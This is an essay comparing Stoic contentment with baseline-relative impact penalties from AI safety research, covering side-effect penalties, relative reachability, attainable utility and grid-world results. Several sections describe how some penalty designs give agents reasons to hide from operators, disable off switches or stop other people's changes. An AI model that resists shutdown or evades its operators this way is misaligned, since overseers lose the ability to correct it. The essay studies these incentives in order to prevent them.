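# Contentment with one's lot and AI objectives scored against a baseline

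## Contentment, and objectives measured against a baseline

Contentment is the attitude of valuing one's situation, whatever it is. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have proposed objectives for AI systems that somewhat resemble it. An ordinary objective gives a system points for completing a task. The proposed objectives also subtract points for departures from a reference point, called a baseline, such as the state of the world when someone switched the system on. An objective is baseline-relative if its score depends on the difference between what happens and a baseline. There are several kinds of contentment and several kinds of baseline, and the comparison depends on which kinds one has in mind.

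### Two ways of lacking nothing

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy around 100 CE, gave the classic statement of this attitude. He wrote in *The Handbook* that people should not demand that events go as they wish, but should "wish them to happen as they do happen". In return he promises, in another translation, "a tranquil flow of life". People ordinarily try to change the world to satisfy a wish, but Epictetus tells his reader to leave the world alone and change the wish instead.

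In his lectures, which survive as *The Discourses of Epictetus*, Epictetus describes a man who complains of solitude when he is alone and of knaves and robbers when he has company. Epictetus says the man should call solitude tranquillity and freedom, and company a festival. He wants the man to welcome these opposite circumstances equally, so he cannot be recommending either one as a target. He even denies that Socrates was in prison, because Socrates was there willingly.

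A Stoic accepts events but still criticises conduct. A magistrate tells Epictetus that he ran from the house while his small daughter lay ill because he could not bear to watch, and adds that most fathers would do the same. Epictetus persuades him that leaving her was neither reasonable nor affectionate. Epictetus thinks the gods hold people accountable only for what is in their power, which is how they judge and use what comes to them. Any comparison with AI has to distinguish accepting events from accepting conduct.

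A person can also lack nothing by getting what they wanted. A woman who longed for a house by the sea and now owns one may be as untroubled as someone who has mastered Epictetus's teaching. But if she has to move inland, she will be dissatisfied until she lives by the sea again, whereas a contented person would value the inland house too.

Rabbi Hyman Schachtel put the contrast into a maxim in 1954: "happiness is not having what you want, but wanting what you have". Psychologists tested it in *Is Happiness Having What You Want, Wanting What You Have, or Both?* They asked participants which of 52 material items they owned and how much they wanted each one. From the answers they computed how much people wanted the things they had, and to what extent they had the things they wanted. Each quantity accounted for differences in happiness that the other did not, so Schachtel was half right. The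 study is good evidence that the two are distinct, but its measure of wanting what one has includes cases that are not contentment. For example, a man who wants the car he owns because he saved for it for ten years is enjoying having met a target.

Descriptions of how contentment feels are loose in the same way. In *Contentment*, Cordaro, Brackett and colleagues (2016) drew on religious, philosophical and psychological traditions and proposed that every experience of contentment rests on "perceived completeness", the perception that the present situation is enough. That seems right as a description, but somebody who has just reached a goal may also find the present complete for a while. In the narrower sense that matters for baselines, contentment means valuing one's situation, whatever it is, and not because a prior target has been met.

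Contentment also differs from happiness, although many philosophers have defined happiness as being satisfied with one's life. Carson (1981), in *Happiness, Contentment and the Good Life*, argues that being contented with one's life is neither necessary nor sufficient for being happy. Carson observes that few philosophers apart from the Stoics have valued contentment highly, and that Nietzsche thought it incompatible with a good life. Knowing that someone is contented therefore doesn't settle whether they are happy or whether their contentment is a good thing.

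### The side effects nobody thought to forbid

The AI proposals come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment. At each step, the agent receives the environment's current state and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

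A designer writing a reward can easily leave things out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent rewarded only for getting from one point to another quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent walks through it. The designer can add a term for vases, but the next room will contain something else that the reward omits.

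*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The first concerns the task, and designers can usually anticipate it because they built the agent for that task. The second concerns how to behave in the environment whatever the task is, and it would have to cover everything else that could go wrong. Penalties for changing the world stand in for this second part. The justification is that people have already arranged their surroundings mostly to suit themselves, so "leave things as they are" is a rough but usable approximation of what they would have asked for.

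Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add in *Conservative Agency* that keeping an agent's effects small gives designers a chance to notice and correct a mistake in its reward before it does serious damage. If a factory robot has already smashed an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a more ambitious hope in *Low-impact agency*, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of getting a powerful AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Research on low impact concerns the "nothing else", and is attractive because this may be easier to specify than the whole range of human values.

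### The general formula

Most of the proposals share one form:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{deviation}(\text{state}, \text{baseline})$$

The baseline is the state, course of events or policy against which the designer scores an outcome. The deviation measure is the rule for turning the difference between outcome and baseline into a number. λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, is the amount of task reward subtracted for each unit of deviation.

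Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, an agent whose task is to make an omelette, to show how λ must be set. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and either breakage amounts to a deviation of 0.5 over the whole run. With λ at 10, the penalty for each breakage is 5 points, so the agent walks round the vase and makes the omelette. With λ below 2 it breaks the vase, and with λ above 100 it makes no omelette. A flat prohibition on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however many points it was worth, so they prefer a penalty to a constraint.

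The workable range is wide in this invented case, but real designers do not know where it lies. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified, and say a designer can seemingly lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is safe in general, because the workable range may be narrow, and a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps can skip it, going from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm.

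Krakovna and colleagues tuned the factor for their experiments by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one with the best performance score. The agent never saw this score, which encoded what the designers wanted. Tuning this way is reasonable in a test of the method, but outside a test designers don't have such a score. If they did, they could use it as the reward.

### Four baselines in one kitchen

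Two of the four common baselines, inaction and stepwise inaction, rely on a do-nothing action, often written "noop". Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that this action has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step.

Imagine that someone switches on a household robot at nine o'clock, in a kitchen with a whole loaf on the table and a cup on the counter. During the next hour the robot puts the cup in the cupboard and a child works her way through the loaf. In the last moment before ten, the child takes the final slice and the robot's arm breaks a glass. Here is what each baseline would be at ten:

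- The starting-state baseline is the kitchen as it stood at nine, when someone switched the robot on.
- The inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be at ten if the robot had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be at ten if the robot had done nothing in place of its last action.
- The previous-state baseline is the kitchen as it was one moment before ten.

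| | Bread | Cup | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual kitchen at ten | gone | in the cupboard | broken |
| Starting-state baseline | whole loaf | on the counter | whole |
| Inaction baseline | gone | on the counter | whole |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | gone | in the cupboard | whole |
| Previous-state baseline | one slice | in the cupboard | whole |

All four baselines count the broken glass as a deviation. The starting-state baseline also penalizes the robot for the bread the child ate. The inaction baseline ignores the bread but penalizes the robot for the cup as well as the glass. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes it only for the glass. The previous-state baseline adds the last slice of bread, because it counts every change in the final moment, no matter who made it.

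"Never acted" can mean two things. Most later work takes it to mean that the robot stands in the kitchen and does nothing. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an early version in 2017, meant that nobody ever switched the robot on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence can change what happens around it.

Naiff and Goel describe a variant of looking back one step that penalizes growth in the deviation since the previous step, where the deviation itself is measured from some other baseline. Adding up the steps cancels the intermediate terms, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. The agent therefore receives no net penalty for a mess it has cleaned up.

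Each choice of baseline assumes something about what is already in good order, and Turner and colleagues spell out the assumption for three of them. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that somebody has already arranged the world suitably. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it. One who uses the stepwise version assumes that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. In the kitchen example, this includes a parent who sees the cup put away and plans breakfast accordingly.

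### Two ways to measure deviation

A simple deviation measure would ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it has no sense of scale: once the agent has broken one vase the baseline is out of reach, and ninety-nine more cost nothing extra. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the environment could be in:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

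Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline and 𝒮 is the set of all states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting there and 0 if it never can. Designers may discount it so that it shrinks with the number of steps needed. The formula averages, over all states, how much harder each is to reach from *s* than from *s′*.

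Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, and a robot that can stand in one of two places, which makes eight possible states. The robot can reach all eight from a baseline with both vases whole. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. The simple measure gives 1 in both cases.

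The second measure starts from attainable utility, which is how well an agent could do at some goal from a given state if it pursued that goal as well as possible. The designer supplies a set 𝒢 of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function, and the measure averages how much the agent's prospects at them have changed:

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big|V_g(s') - V_g(s)\big|$$

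*V<sub>g</sub>*(*s*) is the attainable utility of goal *g* from state *s*. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the measure, reason that harmful accidents tend to affect many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which goal its designers would have chosen on reflection, provided that its ability to achieve other goals rises and falls with its ability to achieve that one. In their experiments on small grid worlds, they drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects that no one had described to the agent. The result is striking, but a grid with a few movable objects leaves little room for goals to be unrelated.

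Their version compares taking an action with doing nothing at that step, and divides the result by the agent's total attainable utility after doing nothing. In most of their grids, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which also ended the run. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal once the run is over, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. When λ exceeded 1, this net reward was negative and the agent never finished.

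Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility in which the goals are to reach each of the possible states. The formulas also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability replaces every negative number with zero, so it penalizes the agent only when a state becomes harder to reach. Attainable utility takes absolute values, so it penalizes any change in the agent's prospects, including an improvement. A designer can combine either treatment with either measure.

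Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable. Suppose the agent predicts that, if it does nothing, its operators will turn it off. Hiding somewhere in the factory would then leave it better able to achieve nearly any goal, so a penalty on all change would discourage hiding, while a penalty on losses alone would not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents penalized for every change left it alone. The pattern did not hold in another grid world, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the run. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a penalty on all change can keep the agent from making improvements people would like.

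Neither treatment distinguishes good changes from bad ones in the world at large. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would count against using it. Designers can try to fix this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but then they have to specify values, which the penalty was meant to let them avoid.

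The kitchen robot has something in common with Epictetus's pupil. Nobody told it how a kitchen ought to look, and in a different kitchen it would have had a different baseline. But Epictetus changes what his pupil values when circumstances change, while the formula only penalizes differences from the baseline. The robot can avoid the penalty by leaving things alone. Depending on the baseline, it may also avoid it by taking the bread away from the child, or by putting the cup back on the counter after it has been rewarded for tidying. Does an agent with such an objective behave as a contented one would?

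## Contentment written as a scoring rule

There are at least four plausible ways to write contentment as a rule that an agent could use to score every situation. They differ on basic matters, such as whether a contented agent would accept a better life if offered one, and whether it would let its operators switch it off.

Suppose an agent can occupy one of three lots and is currently in lot B. An outside judge, who knows what makes a life go well, values lot A at 10, lot B at 6 and lot C at 2. The agent does not share the judge's values and does not know which end of the scale is better, but it can use the gaps between the values as distances: A and B are 4 apart, as are B and C, and A and C are 8 apart.

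### Every lot scores the same

A contented agent might be one that likes all lots equally. If A, B and C have the same score, the agent has no reason to leave B or to stay there. Where it ends up depends on how its program breaks ties, and it will move to C for a hundredth of a point of task reward. A constant is useless as a penalty because it takes the same amount off every plan of a given length. The agent therefore does whatever the task reward alone would have it do, even if that means breaking vases.

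It is also hard to see why a constant score should count as contentment. Turner and colleagues mention a well-known reinforcement learning fact which implies that adding a fixed number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that scores every lot at 10 therefore behaves just like one that scores every lot at −10, at least while neither can end the run early, so its behavior doesn't distinguish contentment from despair.

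The Stoic Epictetus wants people to stop desiring what they cannot control, such as property and reputation, and to keep their desires and aversions for what they can control. *Epictetusian Rationality* (Ponthiere, 2022) puts this teaching into the language of economics and stresses that it is not a call for indifference to everything.

*Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* goes further, arguing that in Stoic theory every intentional action rests on two judgements. The first, which the Stoics called desire, is that something would be good to have. The second, which they called impulse, is that a particular act is appropriate given the first. On this account, an agent that thought nothing better than anything else would have no motive to act. Other scholars, including Brad Inwood and Tad Brennan, read the Stoics as saying that a judgement of appropriateness can move a person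 by itself. Even then, the agent needs a view about which acts are appropriate, and a constant score does not supply one.

### The present lot scores highest

Contentment means valuing the situation one is in, which suggests giving the top score to whichever lot the agent occupies and marking the others down by their distance from it:

$$u(x \mid s) = -|x - s|$$

Here *s* is the lot the agent is in now, its anchor, and *x* is the lot it is considering. The rule uses the previous-state baseline with a very simple deviation measure.

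| Agent's anchor | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| C | −8 | −4 | 0 |

When the agent is in B, it refuses to move to A or C. If somebody carries it to C overnight, then in the morning C scores 0 and B scores −4, so it refuses to go back. Someone who had valued B because she had saved up for it would go back as soon as she could. In this respect the agent resembles a contented person more than a person with a target.

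But a contented woman in an inland house may think a house by the sea would be better and still lack nothing. The agent in C, by contrast, ranks C first, B second and A last, even though A is the best lot of the three.

The agent is also easy to exploit. With λ at 1, an agent in B will give up to 4 points of task reward to stop anyone moving it to C. Once moved, it will give up to 4 points to stop anyone moving it back. Anyone with the power to move it can extract these concessions indefinitely, wherever it is. A contented person would give up much less, because she would expect to be content in C as well.

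### Today's anchor and the later anchor

The agent pays because of how it evaluates the future, which the formula does not specify. An agent that plans ahead has to score the lots it will occupy later, and it can measure them from either the anchor it has today or the anchor it will have by then.

Suppose the agent in B learns that somebody will move it to C tomorrow, and that it will then have a choice: stay in C for all ten days of the plan, or go back to B after one day. Here is what each option costs:

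| | Stay in C for ten days | Return to B after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from today's anchor | 40 | 4 |
| Measured from the later anchor | 4 | 8 |

With today's anchor, the agent loses 4 points for every day in C, so it plans to return. With the later anchor, it loses 4 points on the day it moves and none on the other nine days, because by then it lives in C. Moving back would lose it another 4 points, so it plans to stay.

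An agent that uses today's anchor cannot keep to its own plan. When it wakes up in C, today's anchor is C, so nine days in B would carry a penalty of 36, and it decides not to return. If it could foresee this, it might buy a ticket back to B in advance that it could not cancel. It would then try to get out of the trip on its first day in C. The later anchor avoids this problem because each penalty depends only on where the agent was one step ago and where it is now, so the total for a given journey is the same whenever the agent calculates it.

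The drawback of this consistency is that it no longer matters which lot the agent has. Once the agent has reached a lot, its distance from the anchor is zero, whether the lot is A, B or C. So for an agent that looks ahead correctly, the previous-state baseline turns back into a constant score with a penalty for moving. If the agent stays at B, it does so only to avoid that penalty.

The later anchor still seems closer than the earlier one to how contented people think. They can usually see that they would gradually settle down somewhere else, and an anchor that caught up slowly would model that habituation. Epictetus would want to remove even the toll.

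### Slow drift and ticking clocks

How much a toll on movement protects depends on how it adds up. Suppose the designer squares the distance, so that large changes count for much more than small ones. A fall from A to C is a change of 8. In one step it costs 64. In four steps of 2 it costs 4 each time, or 16 altogether, and in eight steps of 1 it costs 8. In general, a change of *D* that the agent spreads evenly over *n* steps costs

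$$n \left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{n}$$

which is as close to zero as the agent has patience for. If there is something to gain in C, the agent will go there slowly, and at every stage the place it has reached will score as well as A did.

With the plain distance, the agent can't reduce its total penalty by going slowly, since the total is 8 however it divides the move. (A square root would favor leaping, since eight small steps would add up to a penalty of 8 and one leap would incur about 2.8.) But the plain distance penalizes each step only once. If a task earns the agent 1.5 points for every unit it moves, it gains a net half point per unit and never has a reason to stop. The starting-state baseline would penalize it at every step for the whole distance it had come.

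In an online discussion, a commenter asked Stuart Armstrong, who helped propose an early version of the inaction baseline, why the baseline should not be the state one step earlier. Armstrong answered that this would distort the comparison for goals whose value varies with time. For example, suppose the deviation measure includes an auxiliary goal that gives 10 points at noon and nothing afterwards, and that points an hour away count for nine-tenths. The goal is worth 9 at eleven o'clock, 10 at noon and 0 at one. If the baseline were the state an hour earlier, an agent that did nothing would be penalized for a change of 1 at noon and a change of 10 at one. The stepwise inaction baseline compares two states at the same time of day, so these changes cancel out.

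Armstrong also objected that the previous-state baseline would not stop an agent from building a second agent to act for it. That is true, but he had raised the same problem for stepwise inaction, so it is no reason to prefer either baseline. He added that he had never seen a developed version of the idea and didn't know what it might do.

### The undisturbed course of events scores highest

A contented agent might instead welcome whatever will happen if it leaves things alone, which is the stepwise inaction baseline. In the example, the anchor changes from the agent's present lot to the lot it would be in next if it did nothing.

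If lots stay as they are when nobody interferes, the choice between the previous-state and stepwise inaction baselines makes no difference. Under either one, an agent in B refuses A and C, and an agent that somebody has moved to C refuses to return. But suppose the lease on B runs out tonight, and the agent will be in C tomorrow unless it makes some effort to stay. Under the previous-state baseline, the penalty is 4 for C and 0 for B, so the agent tries to keep B. Under stepwise inaction, the default is C, so the penalty is 0 for accepting C and 4 for keeping B, and the agent lets the move happen. It would also let an inheritance move it to A.

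This is much closer to Epictetus, who wanted his pupils to wish for events as they occur. The agent accepts good and bad fortune as they come but will not seek good fortune for itself. If it can get A by asking, asking incurs a penalty of 4.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction for agents that imagine the consequences of an action before they take it. It does so for reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019: the penalty counts each effect only once and is zero when the agent does nothing. But the paper penalises only actions whose imagined results are worse than those of inaction. This kind of penalty would give the agent in B a penalty of 4 for moving to C and none for moving to A. This is more sensible, but the agent now needs information about which end of the ruler is better.

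The question of whether an agent that accepts the default also values it came up in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). A commenter, adamShimi, noted that the default is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes a pedestrian's death, and asked whether the measure should put a value on it. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

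So when the agent lets the lease run out, its score of zero means only that the agent did not cause C, not that it approves of C. A man who watches his neighbour's house burn down may not have caused the fire either, but nobody would call him contented for that reason.

### When the next lot is being off

These rules differ more over shutdown than over any move between A, B and C. Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, commented under Vika's post that he likes comparing with the current state "a lot" and keeps thinking about it, but that it unfortunately seems to give an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. This puzzled adamShimi, who would have expected the agent with the least impact to let people switch it off.

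Turner's answer depends on measuring deviation by attainable utility. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to be running, which pays 1 point per step, and each step into the future multiplies the value of a point by 0.996, the discount that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. For an agent that can stay on indefinitely, this goal is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.996} = 250$$

and for an agent that is off it is worth nothing. The current state, as Turner puts it, is "I'm not shut off now, and i can avoid shutdown". Measured from there, hiding from the operators costs nothing and letting them reach the switch costs 250.

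Stepwise inaction reverses the penalties. If the operators are already on their way, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so shutdown is the baseline. The agent gets no penalty for accepting it and a penalty of about 250 for hiding. If nobody plans to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it running, and it would get a penalty of 250 for switching itself off. Turner and colleagues wanted this combination, an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. It works only if the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown, which is part of the wider problem of delayed effects.

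A constant score doesn't settle whether the agent minds being switched off. If being off counts as another lot with the same score as the rest, the agent doesn't mind it. But if the points stop when the agent is off, a constant score of 1 per step is the same goal that made staying on worth 250, and with a constant of −1 the agent would try to switch itself off. In this case, a constant 10 and a constant −10 lead to different behaviour, but the difference reflects a preference for continuing or stopping, which is not the same as being content or discontented.

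Epictetus lists death with disease and poverty among the things that make people unhappy if they try to avoid them, and he thought death was the change people most needed to accept. A previous-state agent resists being moved by anyone, and it resists death most of all.

### Measuring from what people expected

Stepwise inaction works poorly for activities that go wrong as soon as one stops. In a discussion with Krakovna, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a busy road. If a driver's impact is the difference between what happens when she drives and what would happen if she did nothing, she is being compared with a driver who has gone comatose at the wheel. Drivers who did nothing would crash everywhere, so every driver counts as having a huge impact on everyone else simply by continuing to drive.

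Shah suggested measuring impact against what people expected the driver to do. People expect drivers to drive, so ordinary driving has almost no impact, but passing out at the wheel has a large one.

This rests on Shah's view that people find news impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. A woman in B, for example, might share the judge's values and expect to stay there. If she hears that she will be in C from tomorrow, her forecast drops from 6 to 2, and she feels the loss today. If she had known about C for years, she would feel nothing new when the day came. Shah points out that someone with perfect foresight would never find any news impactful.

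Stoicism offers a parallel. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* quotes an ancient summary in which the ideal Stoic is calm partly because "nothing adverse befalls him unforeseen". The same passage gives another reason, which is that he acts "with reservation", on the understanding that something may prevent him from succeeding. Foresight alone would not be enough for contentment, since a prisoner who correctly expects to go hungry tomorrow may still be miserable.

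Krakovna defended the inaction baseline with the example of a crowded bus ride on which one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. To find the effect of the whole ride, she would compare her state afterwards with her state before she got on. To find the effect of the first passenger, she would compare her state afterwards with what it would have been if he had done nothing and the thief had still taken her wallet. A penalty should count only the agent's own effects, so designers need the second comparison. Shah's baseline gives the same result here, because people don't usually expect a particular stranger to rob them.

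Krakovna proposed comparing a driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads in that comparison would always be empty, so every driver would count as impacted by being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour.

Krakovna's more damaging point was that expectations are hard to use as a baseline. A designer would have to collect a lot of information from people, and an undecided person may not have had a definite expectation. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to code his baseline. He meant it to predict what people would call impactful, and had no firm opinion about the best baseline for preventing a catastrophe.

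In comments under Vika's post, Turner suggests an option between the two positions, in which a designer trains a deliberately "dumber" policy and uses it as the baseline in place of doing nothing. In the driving example, the AI would then be compared with a mediocre driver instead of an unconscious one. This looks more practical than collecting expectations. But somebody has to choose what the dumber policy does, and Turner says it would help to encode what should happen normally. Vika wanted baselines to avoid that kind of judgement.

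### Indifference only to what one cannot control

None of these rules distinguishes between what happens to an agent and what it does. Ponthiere makes this distinction by describing an outcome as a pair of an act, which the person controls, and a circumstance, which the person does not. He then offers two versions of Epictetus's precept.

The stricter version, which he calls the indifference account, requires a person to be indifferent between any two outcomes that share an act and differ only in circumstance. His example has two acts, gardening and playing the flute, and two circumstances, bodily comfort and discomfort. Gardening in comfort must be exactly as good as gardening in discomfort, and the same goes for playing the flute.

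This has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the person prefers gardening to the flute when comfortable, and the flute to gardening when in discomfort. Then:

- gardening in comfort is better than the flute in comfort;
- the flute in comfort is as good as the flute in discomfort;
- the flute in discomfort is better than gardening in discomfort;
- gardening in discomfort is as good as gardening in comfort.

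Together, these preferences imply that gardening in comfort is better than itself. Ponthiere proves more generally that a person who can compare all outcomes and has transitive preferences must rank acts in the same order in every circumstance. This result still holds if transitivity is weakened to rule out only circles containing a strict preference. It fails if only strict preferences have to be transitive, but then the person must accept circles like the one above.

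That is hard to accept, because a good way to live in lot C, such as borrowing from a neighbour, may be foolish in lot A.

Ponthiere's other version requires indifference only between best replies, the best acts in each circumstance. If gardening is best in comfort and playing the flute is best in discomfort, those two outcomes are equally good, and gardening in discomfort is worse than both. Ponthiere links this to Epictetus's remark that everything has two handles but can be carried by only one of them. Someone whose brother treats him unjustly can take hold of either the injustice or the fact that this is his brother.

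Although Ponthiere does not put it this way, one can write the best-replies version as a baseline-relative objective. The baseline is the best the agent could have done in its circumstances:

$$u(a, m) = W(a, m) - \max_{b}\, W(b, m)$$

*W*(*a*, *m*) is the worth of doing *a* in circumstance *m*. Suppose the judge values lots A, B and C at 10, 6 and 2 when the agent uses them well, and at 1 point less when it uses them badly. An agent that cannot choose its lot then scores 0 for using any of the three well and −1 for using it badly. Using A badly therefore scores lower than using C well, even though the judge values the first at 9 and the second at 2.

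Ponthiere leans towards the stricter version, the indifference account, partly because of adaptive preference, in which people adjust their wants to what is available. He imagines somebody who may or may not win public office. If they would rather desire recognition if elected and tranquillity if not, their desires are adaptive. The indifference account excludes this because the ranking of desires cannot depend on the election, while the best-replies version allows it.

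Adaptive desires make satisfaction a poor guide to how well people are doing, so Ponthiere counts excluding them as an advantage. He adds that the best-replies version looks better if Epictetus's teaching is meant to close the gap between what people want and what they can have. This second point seems to matter more for contentment. Epictetus told a man to call solitude tranquillity and company a festival. To do that, the man has to respond differently to different circumstances, which the indifference account makes difficult.

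For Ponthiere, the stricter version also has the advantage of encouraging cooperation. Other people's acts are circumstances too, so a player who follows it must be indifferent to what the other player does. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An indifferent player must then also get 3 from cooperating with a defector and 1 from defecting against a cooperator, so she does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. Both versions of the precept rule out the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Only the stricter version guarantees cooperation here, and Ponthiere considers this the strongest argument for it. An outside judge might be less impressed, since other players can take advantage of such a person indefinitely without making her worse off in her own estimation.

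### The nearest rule, and the open door

For lots the agent cannot choose, the best-replies version comes closest to contentment. The agent is as well off in C as in A, it does not pay anyone to leave it in B, and it still has a reason to use its lot well. Among the baselines AI researchers use, stepwise inaction is the closest, because the agent accepts whatever is coming anyway. However, no way of living in the lot it gets is better or worse for the agent than any other.

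The problem arises when the agent can move from B to A. Moving is then one of its available acts, so the best response to being in B is to leave, and staying scores 6 − 10, or −4. Within any one circumstance, subtracting the best available result changes every score by the same amount, so the agent makes the same choice it would have made by maximizing *W* directly. It accepts what it cannot change but tries to improve everything else as any other maximizer would, so the more it can do, the fewer differences in circumstance it is indifferent to. Ponthiere acknowledges that control is a complex notion and leaves the problem aside.

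This also makes the rule a poor safeguard. Unlike a penalty for side effects, it does not restrain an agent whose designers left the vase out of *W*. The model cannot represent shutdown either, because Ponthiere assumes that every act is possible in every circumstance, and an agent that is off cannot act.

No single score may be able to represent contentment. If A is available to an agent in B, the agent can score A higher and want to leave, score it lower and refuse an improvement, or score the two the same and have no reason to do either. A contented person fits none of these descriptions. She values B, would take A if there were good reason to, and would not feel the lack of A if it became unavailable.

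The Stoics could describe her because they separated desire from impulse. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* notes that Epictetus tells beginners to suspend desire for now and keep acting from impulse. She can therefore judge that walking through the door is appropriate without believing she needs what is on the other side. By contrast, a reward function uses one number both to measure how good a lot is and to move the agent towards it.

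## Two fixed baselines and the behaviour they produce

A designer sets the starting-state or inaction baseline before the agent takes its first step, and nothing the agent does later can change it. The two baselines are the same if only the agent changes anything, but they differ once other things happen in the world, and each then gives the agent a reason to do something its designers never wanted. An agent with a starting-state baseline (a starting-state agent) tends to stop other people from changing things. An agent with an inaction baseline (an inaction agent) may undo what it has just been rewarded for.

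### The 2018 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of behaviour in small grid worlds. They compared the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, combining each with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability. Unreachability measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The experiments also varied whether distant states counted for less, using either a discount of 0.99 per step or no discount, and whether relative reachability and attainable utility counted every change or only losses.

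Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs, exploring less and less until it acted only on what it had learned. It had access to a perfect simulator of what would have happened if it had done nothing. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and scaled the average score so that 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the bad behaviour they had built that world to reveal. They tuned λ separately for each penalty in each world, so a score of 0 means none of the eight values they tried led to good behaviour.

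In the four worlds, the agent should leave a diner's sushi alone, rescue a vase and keep it whole, move a box without trapping it in a corner, and let its operators switch it off.

| | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 (unreachability: about the same as no penalty) | high | near 1 (unreachability: 0) | left alone |
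| Inaction baseline | near 1 | 0 with most measures | near 1 (unreachability: 0) | disabled if the measure counts only losses in reachability or attainable utility |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | near 1 | high | near 1 (unreachability: 0) | – |

In the sushi and vase worlds, agents with no penalty did well, and a penalty meant to prevent harm brought the score down to 0. The box world shows why designers don't simply drop the penalty. There the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Without a penalty, the agent always trapped the box. An unreachability penalty didn't help, because after either push the agent is on the wrong side of the box and can never restore the exact starting position. Both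 routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalize the corner push more, because a box in a corner closes off far more options than a box beside a wall.

### The diner's sushi

In the sushi world, a restaurant's conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry diner eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the run, and its task doesn't involve the sushi. One route to the goal passes through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt. Another avoids the dish and takes the same number of steps, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer either route.

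Now the agent is also penalised for departing from the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi. If half of all possible states contain an uneaten dish, the agent can reach none of them once the diner has eaten, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.5. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt instead, it can still reach most of them, and the deviation is, say, 0.1. With λ at 10, the penalty is 5 points a step if the diner eats and 1 point a step if the agent knocks the dish off. The routes are otherwise equal, so the agent removes the dish and the diner goes hungry. A much smaller λ would have the same result.

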